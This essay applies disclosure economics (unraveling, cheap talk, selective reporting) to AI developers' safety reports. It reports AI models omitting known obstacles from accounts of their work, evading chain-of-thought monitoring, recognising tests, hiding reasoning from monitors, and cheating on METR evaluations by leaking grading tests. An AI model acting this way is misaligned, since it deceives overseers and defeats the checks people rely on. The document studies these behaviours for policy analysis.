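# The economics of voluntary disclosure and AI safety information

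## What AI developers know and who would want to know it

A firm makes a voluntary disclosure when it releases information that no rule requires. For example, a carmaker might publish crash-test results where no law demands them, or a software company might warn its users of a flaw nobody else has noticed. In economists' best-known account of when firms do this, a firm with good news and a free way to prove it will disclose it, so buyers can assume the worst of any firm that stays silent. This prediction can fail if any one of several conditions is not met.

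Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test these models and use them in-house before selling them, so they learn things about the models' safety that outsiders cannot observe. Laws in the European Union and California require some reporting, but developers still choose much of what everyone else learns.

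### Kinds of safety information

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what a developer could report into three groups: how it builds and deploys its models, what risks and harms it has found, and what it does to reduce them. Five kinds of information within those groups bear most directly on whether a model is dangerous.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could do serious harm, such as breaking into a protected network, if someone asked it to and no safeguard stopped it. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's findings that both models met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold, which is lower, for biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the High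 threshold for AI self-improvement.

Developers also look for signs that a model deceives its users or does more than they asked. OpenAI reported that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. These last two findings weaken the rest of the evidence, since a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test.

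Developers learn where their safeguards fail, meaning the refusals, filters and monitors that are meant to prevent misuse of a model's capabilities. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. It adjusted what the models refuse, and thezvi judged that this restored some of the lost resistance.

Incidents in training or internal use are harder for outsiders to see. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described giving some of its staff a model it had trained for long tasks. They saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Its customers would not have known about any of this if OpenAI had not disclosed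 it. Public records cover such incidents poorly. Kolt and colleagues noted in 2024 that the AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports but left out near misses because it covered only tangible harm from deployed systems.

The last kind concerns models that the developer has not released. In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it.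 Because the sources are anonymous and the claims come without test results, an outsider can conclude that many insiders are worried but cannot tell how dangerous the models are.

### Where the information appears

Developers disclose safety information mainly through system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that they publish with their models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) covers the model's capabilities, its safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, sabotage, awareness of being evaluated, and dangerous capabilities. These documents are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has 27 pages on monitorability (how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions) before the dangerous-capability results begin on page 71. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception" and chapters on internal deployment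 and threat modelling.

In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which capabilities it will test for, what level of each would count as dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which sets the High and Critical thresholds. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the tests tied to that policy first. A framework gives no evidence about any particular model, but readers who know which tests a developer promised can notice when a result is missing. A developer can also use the framework's terms to give early warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that Astra, which it had not yet released, might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold.

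Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, separate documents on the risk from its models, and updates them through its system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has sections on how that model changes the analysis in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic wrote no new report for Opus 4.8, saying that it did not advance the frontier beyond an earlier model, Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card's verdict of "very low" alignment risk is more reassuring than the evidence allows, partly because the model may detect when it is being tested and partly because similar AI models did the judging. The critique does not claim that the model is unsafe.

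Developers publish incident reports less regularly because the reports follow events. OpenAI, for example, has given an account of its long-running model and has acknowledged that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

All of these come from the developer. Outside evaluators supply a smaller body of evidence, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a recent example. AISI, the AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, built a simulated company network with serious defences and no planted way in, then had each model try to take over the research systems without human help. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost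 $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore good evidence that the newer models can get through a defended network on their own, but weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with the public version.

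Outside evaluators sometimes reach conclusions that are hard to reconcile with the developer's. Anthropic decided that its November 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not trigger the second of its threat models for autonomy. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, rejects that decision, citing an estimate published days earlier by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model of similar ability, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other. But without METR's access, outsiders would have had only Anthropic's own account.

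### Who would use it

Customers choose between models and decide how much to entrust to them. A firm that lets a model act on its files and accounts would want to know that the model omits obstacles from its reports. Customers also need to know what other people can do with the same product. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* argues that after the release of GPT-6.2, banks must assume that attackers have the same tools as the banks' own security teams.

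Whether customers reward developers for telling them such things is less clear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can copy. Almost all had a model card, a document similar to a system card but shorter, and about three quarters had fields on safety. Downloads had no meaningful relation to how much the card contained on safety and governance. The study measured this content by counting keywords, which is crude, and downloading a free model is not the same as buying access to a frontier one. Still, the result does not support the idea that users prefer better-documented models.

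Safety information helps investors judge what a company is worth, because a dangerous model can lead to a delayed release, a lawsuit or a new regulation. The sums at stake are large. Bloomberg put the valuation in OpenAI's latest funding round at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reported that those shares fell below their offer price for the first time on the day the Axios article appeared. It did not claim that the article caused the fall, and a single morning's trading could not establish that.

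An AI developer's staff are an audience for safety information as well as a source of it. An engineer may know little about what another team's tests found, and learning more can lead her to object, resign or speak to a journalist. Some of the insiders Mills cites want their companies to stop training new models. Employees told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic answered that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

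Regulators and other officials can use the information in ways that customers cannot. Kolt and colleagues describe a scheme in which national security experts who receive a report of a new cyber or biological capability could ask for further tests or propose new rules. Officials can also warn others. After AISI's test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

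The public has the least access and may have a lot at stake, since a model that helps an attacker can hurt people who neither sold nor bought it. Economists call this third-party harm. Citizens can act on safety information mainly by taking precautions and pressuring their representatives. After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar called for oversight of the laboratories and said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, according to IBTimes UK.

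Some information should go only to certain audiences, because a full account of how a model defeats a network's defences would help attackers as much as defenders. Kolt and colleagues propose giving details of training and deployment to governments alone, and sharing findings on risks and safeguards with independent experts and with other developers that report in return. A developer that publishes nothing on a subject may therefore still have told a government about it.

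### Withholding, lying and cheap talk

Withholding information is different from lying about it. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and its model fails three. If the developer publishes only the seven passes, it withholds the failures but says nothing false. This is selective reporting, which means publishing true results chosen from a larger set because they look good. If the developer reports the three failures as passes, it is lying. Readers who know there were ten tests can draw a conclusion about three missing results, but if the failures are reported as passes, no results are missing to alert them.

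Developers sometimes reveal that they are withholding information by describing a test without giving its results. Comparing cards from late 2025 in *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google had done this with tests of its Gemini 3 Pro model, and found several similar cases in Anthropic's much longer card. Readers who have never heard of a test are worse off, because they have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

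Verifiable evidence is information that a firm can withhold but cannot fake, because outsiders can check it. Cheap talk is a claim that a firm can make freely and nobody can check. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model". *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) distinguishes this statement from benchmark claims. A developer could make it whatever its tests had found, so the statement alone should not persuade a careful reader. Vague warnings have the same problem. Chae and colleagues found that many model cards conceded that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing how anyone had tested it or when it failed.

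Much of what a system card contains lies between the two. Outsiders can repeat some tests once a model is on sale, but they cannot test an unreleased model, and they need the developer's help to test one with its safeguards switched off. Even published scores can be hard to compare because, as Campsie and colleagues observe, laboratories may run the same benchmark in different versions or with different tools.

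### Two questions

Anyone judging these documents and their gaps needs to know which of the economists' conditions hold for AI developers, because that determines how much can be inferred when a developer leaves something out. They also need to know what compulsory disclosure would change. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, describes a voluntary route, in which developers commit in advance to report, and a regulatory route with penalties for misreporting. A law could impose a disclosure duty, which requires a firm to reveal what it knows, or a testing duty, which requires it to run specified tests. A firm that has never run a test can satisfy a disclosure duty without revealing anything.

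The analysis starts with the ideal case, where proof is free and everyone knows that the firm has it. AI may differ from that case because outsiders cannot verify a report, disclosure is costly, outsiders do not know the evidence exists, or the developer avoids running the test. Customers may also be unwilling to pay for safety that protects other people, and readers may draw the wrong conclusion from silence. After checking for these differences, we can use the record of voluntary sustainability reports and of products whose disclosure became compulsory to help decide what a law should require and judge the laws already in force.

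## Working out what silence means when disclosure is free and provable

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad, they pay the same price for all of them, and the sellers of good products may leave the market. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyzes this problem using second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose there are five cars, graded from 1 to 5. Buyers value a car at $1,000 per grade and owners value it at $800 per grade, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Because buyers cannot see the grades, they offer $3,000, the value of an average car. The owners of the two best cars value them at $3,200 and $4,000, so they keep them. The average grade on offer falls to 2 and the price to $2,000, so the owner of the grade 3 car, who values it at $2,400, keeps it too. The price then falls to $1,500, and the owner of the grade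 2 car, who values it at $1,600, also drops out, leaving only the worst car to be sold.

Sellers who can prove their quality can do so instead of leaving the market. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) examined this option with examples from the labour market and found that certification "unravels from the top down". The best sellers prove their quality, which lowers the average among the rest and gives the next-best sellers a reason to do the same, until only the worst stay silent. Economists call this reasoning unraveling.

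Other economists soon made the argument more general. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) dealt with bidders for a company's shares. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) extended the result to any seller who knows more about a product than its buyers do. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) modeled it as a game between a salesman and a customer. Later writers, such as Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, credit the result to these four works together. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) surveyed the theory that followed, asking when sellers will report everything relevant, what they withhold otherwise, and what role remains for the law.

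### Five developers with provable grades

Suppose five AI developers each sell one model, and the models have safety grades of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own model's grade and can prove it for free. Buyers know all this but cannot see which model has which grade. They will pay $10 per point of expected grade, so a model with a proven grade of 4 sells for $40.

If all five developers stay silent, buyers expect a grade of 3 and pay $30. The developers with grades 4 and 5 can get $40 and $50 by proving their grades, so they do. Buyers now know that a silent developer has a grade of 1, 2 or 3. The average is 2, so the price of a silent developer's model drops to $20. The grade 3 developer, which had nothing to gain at the start, now gains $10 by disclosing. That leaves grades 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5 and a price of $15. The grade 2 developer discloses and gets $20. The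 grade 1 developer gets $10 whether it discloses or not.

The rounds are only a way to work out the answer. Buyers who can follow the whole argument will pay $10 for a silent model from the first day, and developers that expect this will disclose at once. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller, because they can infer from its motives what its silence must mean.

As a group, the developers take in $150 whether they all stay silent or all disclose. With disclosure, the grade 5 developer gains $20 and the grade 4 developer gains $10, while the grade 2 developer loses $10 and the grade 1 developer loses $20. The five could therefore agree to stay silent without losing anything on average, but the developer with the highest grade would have a reason to break the agreement as soon as it learned its grade.

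A developer might instead say something true but vague, such as "our model has at least grade 2". Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, since with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers assume the worst that the statement allows, so the vague developer gets $20, the price of grade 2, and a developer with a higher grade does better by stating it exactly.

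The argument also works for a single seller. When many sellers compete, the good ones fairly obviously want to stand out. Grossman was more interested in a monopolist, because buyers know least about new products and a new product often has only one seller. The five grades can then be the grades that one developer's model might have. If the developer says nothing, buyers work out which grades would have been worth proving and conclude that the model is grade 1. Grossman also assumed that the seller would never deal with these buyers again, so it has no reputation to protect and the strongest motive to mislead them, yet it still discloses.

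### The general proof

The firms that disclose nothing form a silent pool, whose members outsiders cannot tell apart. Let v₁, v₂ and so on be the prices that buyers would pay for each proven quality, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of the pool that have each quality. Buyers pay every member of the pool the average:

p = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ

Call the price of the best quality in the pool v*. If the firm with that quality discloses, its gain is

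v* − p = s₁(v* − v₁) + s₂(v* − v₂) + … + sₙ(v* − vₙ)

No term on the right can be negative, because no member of the pool is worth more than v*. If the members differ in quality, at least one term is positive, so the best member gains by disclosing and the pool is unstable. A pool is stable only if all its members have the same quality, and since every better firm has disclosed, that is the worst quality there is.

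Milgrom proves the result in another way, which also covers vague statements. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. He can always reveal everything, so he never accepts less than full disclosure would bring, and the customer's estimate of the product is never too low. A customer who reasons correctly also does not overestimate the product on average, so the estimate can never be too high either. In the example, the five developers must receive at least $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and the buyers will pay $150 in total, so each developer receives exactly the price of its own grade.

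### What the proof assumes

Six conditions support the result, and each one supports a particular step.

1. Outsiders can verify the evidence. The best firm in the pool can collect the price of its true quality only if worse firms cannot show the same evidence. Anyone can check the weight of a diamond, in one of Grossman's examples, but nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. He shows that a warranty can sometimes replace proof. A buyer with complete cover against failure has no need to know the quality, and should be suspicious of a seller who offers less. This requires the buyer and seller to be able to agree on whether a failure has occurred.

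2. Disclosure is free. The proof shows that the best firm's gain is positive, but the gain may be small. If 96 of every 100 developers had grade 5 and there was one at each lower grade, a silent model would sell for $49, and a disclosure cost of $2 would be enough to keep the best developers quiet. Readers' time matters as well. In a variant of his model, Milgrom lets the customer take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports his most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that everything else is no better than the least favourable fact reported. Someone who has time for only a few pages of a system card is in a similar position.

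3. Outsiders know that the firm knows. Buyers lower the price of a silent model because they believe that its developer is hiding a grade. If the developer might have no evidence to show, its silence could be innocent. Milgrom acknowledged that his model in effect lets the customer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme form of verification.

4. The firm's knowledge is given. The proof begins with a firm that already knows its quality and asks only whether it will reveal it. Nothing in the proof shows that the firm would choose to find out. A developer that expects to have to explain a bad result may prefer not to run the test.

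5. The audience rewards better news. Proving a higher grade has to bring a higher price, or some other benefit that the firm cares about. If buyers paid $30 for every model whatever its grade, v* would equal p and nobody would gain by leaving the pool. The lack of any clear reward in Chae and colleagues' download data is a reason not to take this condition for granted.

6. The audience reasons correctly. When the developers with grades 4 and 5 disclose, the price of a silent model has to fall from $30 to $20. If buyers kept paying $30, the other three developers could stay silent and lose nothing. Developers must also expect buyers to reason in this way. Milgrom describes the customer's attitude as "extreme skepticism", and people in the laboratory experiments run by Jin and colleagues often fell short of it.

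Milgrom's proof also requires the customer to act on any report that bears on the purchase, as a self-interested buyer would. Without this requirement, the customer could ignore everything the salesman reports, and the salesman would then have no reason to report anything useful. Neither could do better by changing his behaviour alone, so this would be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense, even though no information passes between them. An audience that has stopped reading safety reports would not meet the requirement.

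The right response to silence depends on which condition has failed. If disclosure is costly, a silent developer may be safer than the worst one, but not by enough to justify the cost of proving it. If outsiders do not know whether evidence exists, some silent developers may have nothing to report. If the audience does not reward safety, even the safest developer may not bother to prove it. A reader can treat a missing result as the worst possible one only if all six conditions hold.

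### Banning false claims and requiring disclosure

If the six conditions hold, a law requiring disclosure changes very little. In the example, it would force the grade 1 developer to disclose its grade, but buyers have already worked that out from its silence, so the price stays at $10.

Grossman used this result to assess disclosure laws, as distinct from anti-fraud laws, which only forbid a seller to lie. He considered only truthful statements, to see what a disclosure law would add if lying was already impossible. He concluded that it would add nothing for facts a seller can prove for free, because a seller cannot mislead rational buyers by withholding them. Supporters of disclosure laws, by contrast, argued that sellers hide facts they could reveal at almost no cost, so as to mislead buyers.

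Under his assumptions, even the ban on lying has a limited effect. A seller whose claims anyone can check at no cost will be willing to guarantee them, and buyers will treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The ban matters more when checking is slow or expensive, because the threat of punishment can then make buyers believe claims they would not check themselves.

According to Jin and colleagues, the result has encouraged governments to make disclosure cheaper and easier to verify, in the hope of getting the benefits of mandatory disclosure without requiring it. Their examples include standardised displays, certification agencies and truth-in-advertising laws. Some cities send restaurants a hygiene scorecard and let them choose whether to post it on the door. Many restaurants did not post their grades until a law required it, which suggests that at least one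 of the result's conditions did not hold.

By this reasoning, a lawmaker regulating AI would punish false statements in system cards, and perhaps pay for independent checks, but let developers choose what the cards contain. That policy would be sensible if all six conditions held for frontier developers. A lawmaker who doubts any of them has to ask whether a disclosure duty would fix the one that fails. The reasoning is also no argument against a testing duty, because the proof takes what the developer knows as given.

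Full disclosure also does not make the models in the example safer, because their grades are fixed. If developers could change their grades, full disclosure could encourage them to improve. A developer that moved from grade 2 to grade 3 and proved it would earn another $10 per sale, but if every developer stayed silent, buyers would not notice the improvement and would pay no more for it.

### When the audience makes the offer

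In the example, the developer receives the full value of whatever grade it proves, but it might not if the buyer set the terms. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where a sender can disclose evidence and a receiver then makes an offer. As in Grossman's and Milgrom's work, the sender can be vague but cannot lie. In many of these cases the sender never gains by revealing everything, so the unraveling argument fails.

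Their main application concerns a customer who knows how much she values a product and can show evidence of it to a monopolist before he sets a price. If she proves that the product is worth $80 to her, he charges $80, and she is no better off than if she had bought nothing.

Suppose customers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and the product costs nothing to supply. If nobody discloses their value, the monopolist does best by charging $50, so a customer who values the product at $40 does not buy. She could prove her value, but he would then charge her $40 and she would still gain nothing.

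Now suppose that customers who value the product at less than $50 prove only that, while the others prove only that they value it at $50 or more. The monopolist's best price is $25 for the lower group and still $50 for the upper group. Customers who value the product at between $25 and $50 now gain by buying it, and nobody else loses. In a third possible outcome, every customer proves her exact value, the monopolist charges her that amount, and no customer gains anything.

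All three outcomes are stable as long as the monopolist responds to unexpected evidence by assuming the customer has the highest value consistent with it. A customer who departs from the usual pattern then faces a price at least as high as her value, so she gains nothing. The monopolist is as suspicious as Milgrom's customer, but his suspicion does not force customers to reveal everything, because full disclosure would not benefit them.

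Ali and colleagues prove a more general version, showing that voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any pair of average payoffs for the sender and receiver that information design can produce. In information design, the sender commits, before she learns her own situation, to a rule that determines what the receiver will find out. The possible outcomes range from full disclosure through many kinds of partial disclosure to complete silence.

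The theorem depends on three assumptions. First, the sender must never do strictly better by revealing everything than by leaving the receiver uncertain. Second, every possible report must have a worst-case type, one that no other sender able to make that report would want to be mistaken for. The third assumption is technical, and is roughly that a slight change in the receiver's beliefs can steer his response without greatly changing what he earns. The theorem also concerns large sets of possible sender types. If there are only a few types and each is fairly likely, voluntary disclosure may not achieve everything that a rule could.

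A sender may have no reason to reveal everything even when the receiver lacks full bargaining power. In one example, chance decides whether the customer or the monopolist makes the final offer. The customer's evidence affects the price only when the monopolist makes the offer, and in that case proving her exact value still gains her nothing. So even if she made the offer nine times out of ten, she would have no reason to reveal everything.

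This is consistent with the older theorem. Ali and colleagues include a simple version of it, in which the receiver tries to match his action to the sender's quality and the sender always wants a higher action. The sender with the best quality strictly prefers to reveal it, which violates their first assumption, and full disclosure is again the only possible outcome. The two cases differ in whether proof brings the sender better treatment, the fifth condition on the list.

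A developer that sells to many customers at a price that rises with proven safety is in the position Grossman described. Suppose instead that a government department is the only buyer, and that it knows each of the five models costs $8 to supply. It can offer a little over $8 whatever the grade, so a developer that proves grade 5 earns no more than one that says nothing. Disclosure could even hurt a developer if a regulator demanded the most expensive safeguards each developer could afford. A developer that proved it had a large budget would face a heavier demand, so silence about its budget would not show that the budget was small.

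## Checking whether outsiders can verify what is reported

In the example of the five developers, the one with the safest model charged $50 because it could prove its grade. Suppose instead that buyers cannot check a grade and nobody punishes a false claim. If claiming grade 5 raised the price to $50, all five developers would claim it. Buyers who expect this learn nothing from the claim and pay $30 for every model. They also have no reason to pay a silent developer less, because a safe developer gains nothing by speaking.

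Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such claims can still be informative, using the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability. The employer wants to put able people in a demanding job and less able people in an easier one. If every applicant prefers the job that suits her ability, the employer can ask her and believe the answer, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, everyone will claim high ability and the employer has to ignore the claims. A developer whose price rises with its reputation for safety is like the applicant who wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, so safe and unsafe developers say the same things.

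Often the side that knows the truth and the side that acts on it want similar but not identical things. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that the informed side then reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

Suppose a hospital is deciding what share of its paperwork to give to an AI model without human review. The right share depends on how reliable the model is, which only the developer knows. The hospital thinks every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely to be the right one. The developer charges by usage, so it would like the share to be 10 percentage points higher than the right one. It would not want much more than that, because it would lose business if the model failed at the hospital.

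The developer cannot credibly state an exact figure, because it would add 10 points, the hospital would subtract 10, and the developer would then add 20. But it can credibly choose between two vague statements. Suppose it recommends "limited use" when the right share is below 30% and "extensive use" when it is above. The hospital responds with the middle of each range, 15% or 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, the developer would like 40%, which is 25 points from either response, so it has no preference between the two statements. Below 30% it prefers the hospital to choose 15%, and above 30% it prefers 65%, so it has no reason to lie.

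Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the boundary for this version of the model. If the developer wants b points more than the hospital does, the boundary x must satisfy

x + b = ½ [x/2 + (x + 100)/2], which gives x = 50 − 2b

The boundary is 30 when b = 10 and falls to zero when b = 25, at which point the hospital can no longer believe anything the developer says. The developer can make more precise statements when its interests are closer to the hospital's.

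An admission of bad news is easier to believe, because a developer that wants to look safe has no reason to invent a failure. OpenAI's report that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak is therefore fairly convincing even without outside confirmation. A warning that a model is dangerously capable is harder to judge, since it also advertises the model's power.

### Three grades of evidence

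*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. It helps to separate bare assertions, results from the developer's own tests, and results that an outsider has reproduced or audited.

Outside evaluations can also rely on bare assertions. When METR assessed an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR itself measured the model's skill at software tasks. But its conclusion about risk also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the model's capabilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR listed these assurances, said it had not verified them, and assumed they were true.

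A result from the developer's own test is more specific than an assertion, so lying about it is riskier. An employee might leak the real figure, or a customer might get a different one after the model's release. A reader can therefore give some weight to a reported score. But these risks do little to stop a developer from choosing which true scores to report.

An outsider who reruns a test or inspects the developer's records can catch both false figures and missing ones. AISI's attack on the simulated company network is in this grade. Such checks may be uncommon in published safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten AI alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot sample coded by one person, and the confidence interval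 for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 28%.

Many statements combine a fact that outsiders can check with an interpretation that they cannot. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) shows that the combination can achieve more than either part alone. In one example, a firm has jobs in finance and accounting. Half the applicants are unskilled, and the rest are equally likely to be financial analysts or accountants. Skilled applicants have a degree, but the degree does not show the subject. All applicants prefer finance. The firm gains 1 from a good match and loses 2 from a bad one, so it rejects anyone who only makes claims. It also rejects anyone who only shows a degree, because hiring someone with a 50% chance of being a good match has an expected payoff of ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½.

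If applicants show the degree and also name a department, some of them get jobs. Suppose analysts always name finance and accountants name each department half the time. An applicant with a degree who names accounting must be an accountant, so the firm hires her. One who names finance is an analyst with probability two thirds, which makes the firm indifferent about hiring her, and it hires half of these applicants. An accountant then does equally well with either claim. Once the degree has ruled out the worst case, even unproven claims carry some information. Similarly, a developer's explanation of why a test matters deserves more attention once an outsider has confirmed the score.

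### Choosing which results to show

A developer can mislead readers with results that are all true. Suppose a safe model passes a noisy test 90% of the time and an unsafe model passes it 20% of the time. A safe model is then 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 times as likely to pass on a single run. A reader who initially thought the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe should, after seeing one pass, put the chance that it is safe at 82%.

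Now suppose the developer runs ten independent tests of this kind and can report only one result. An unsafe model fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so its developer can report a pass 89% of the time. The developer of a safe model almost always can. The likelihood ratio for a reported pass falls to about 1.1 to 1, and the reader's probability that the model is safe should rise only from 50% to 53%.

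| Tests run | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one | How far one chosen pass favours "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 to 1 |

The published result is the same in every row, so a reader who does not know how many tests the developer ran cannot tell how strong the evidence is. Publishing more results helps, but less than one might expect. Three passes from the only three tests run favour "safe" by 91 to 1, but three passes selected from ten tests favour it by only about 3 to 1.

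If the report instead has room for all ten results and readers know there were ten, they can treat the nine missing results as failures, by the unraveling argument. Since an unsafe model is eight times as likely to fail a test as a safe one, one pass and nine failures favour "unsafe" by almost 30 million to 1, so the developer would have done better to show every pass it had.

The tests also have to be independent. If all ten measured nearly the same thing, an unsafe model that failed one would usually fail the others, and its developer would gain little by choosing among them. Real safety tests probably overlap somewhat, so 1.1 to 1 is closer to a worst case than to a typical figure.

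One remedy is to take away the developer's choice of which results to report. In *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, Fishman and Hagerty (1990) studied someone who can prove only some of what he knows. They found that limiting his choice of what to show can, under certain circumstances, make his disclosures more informative. In the example, requiring the developer to publish the first test, whatever the result, restores the ratio of 4.5 to 1 without lengthening the report. A safety framework that names the tests in advance could have the same effect, provided that readers check whether any are missing.

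Selection can also help the reader. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compared a result drawn at random with the best of several, assuming the reader knows how many there were. Suppose tests produce scores instead of passes, unsafe models average 50 and safe ones 60, and random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten scores averages about 65 for an unsafe model and 75 for a safe one, with a standard deviation of about 6. The gap between the models is still 10 points, but the scores vary less, so a reader who adjusts for selection can tell the models apart more easily.

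Whether the best of ten scores is more informative than a single random score depends on the type of error. It is less informative if large lucky scores are more common than under a bell curve, as with exponential noise. Even with a bell curve, the reader is worse off if the developer publishes only scores above some cutoff. When a report gives only a pass, the reader has no score to adjust downward.

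### One model with three time horizons

A developer or evaluator also chooses how to score a test, and that choice can matter as much as which results they select. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

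GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR was using to grade it, and in another it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR's standard method counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

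The uncertainty ranges are also wide. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the standard figure and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour figure. The second interval is wider because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that only five of the 228 tasks in the set are meant to take 16 hours or longer. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

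A developer could have quoted 270 hours to impress customers or 11.3 hours to reassure a regulator, and either figure would have been accurate under a stated rule. A reader who saw only one figure, without the rule, could not have known that the other existed. METR published all three figures and said which one followed its usual method.

The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR put that model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes if it counted cheating as success. The choice changed a later model's result by a factor of more than 20, so it is not enough for a developer to have explained its scoring rules once.

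### Models that recognise tests

So far the example has assumed that a model behaves the same in a test as it would anywhere else. Suppose instead that an unsafe model can recognise half of the tests it takes, and behaves well whenever it does. Its pass rate rises from 20% to 60%, and a single honestly reported pass favours "safe" by only 1.5 to 1. If it recognises every test, it always passes. The safe model still fails one test in ten by accident, so a pass then slightly favours "unsafe". Navaie argues more generally that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception.

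Outside verification does not solve this problem, and neither do more tests of the same kind. An evaluator who repeats the test on a model that recognises it will get another pass and will correctly report that the developer's figure was accurate.

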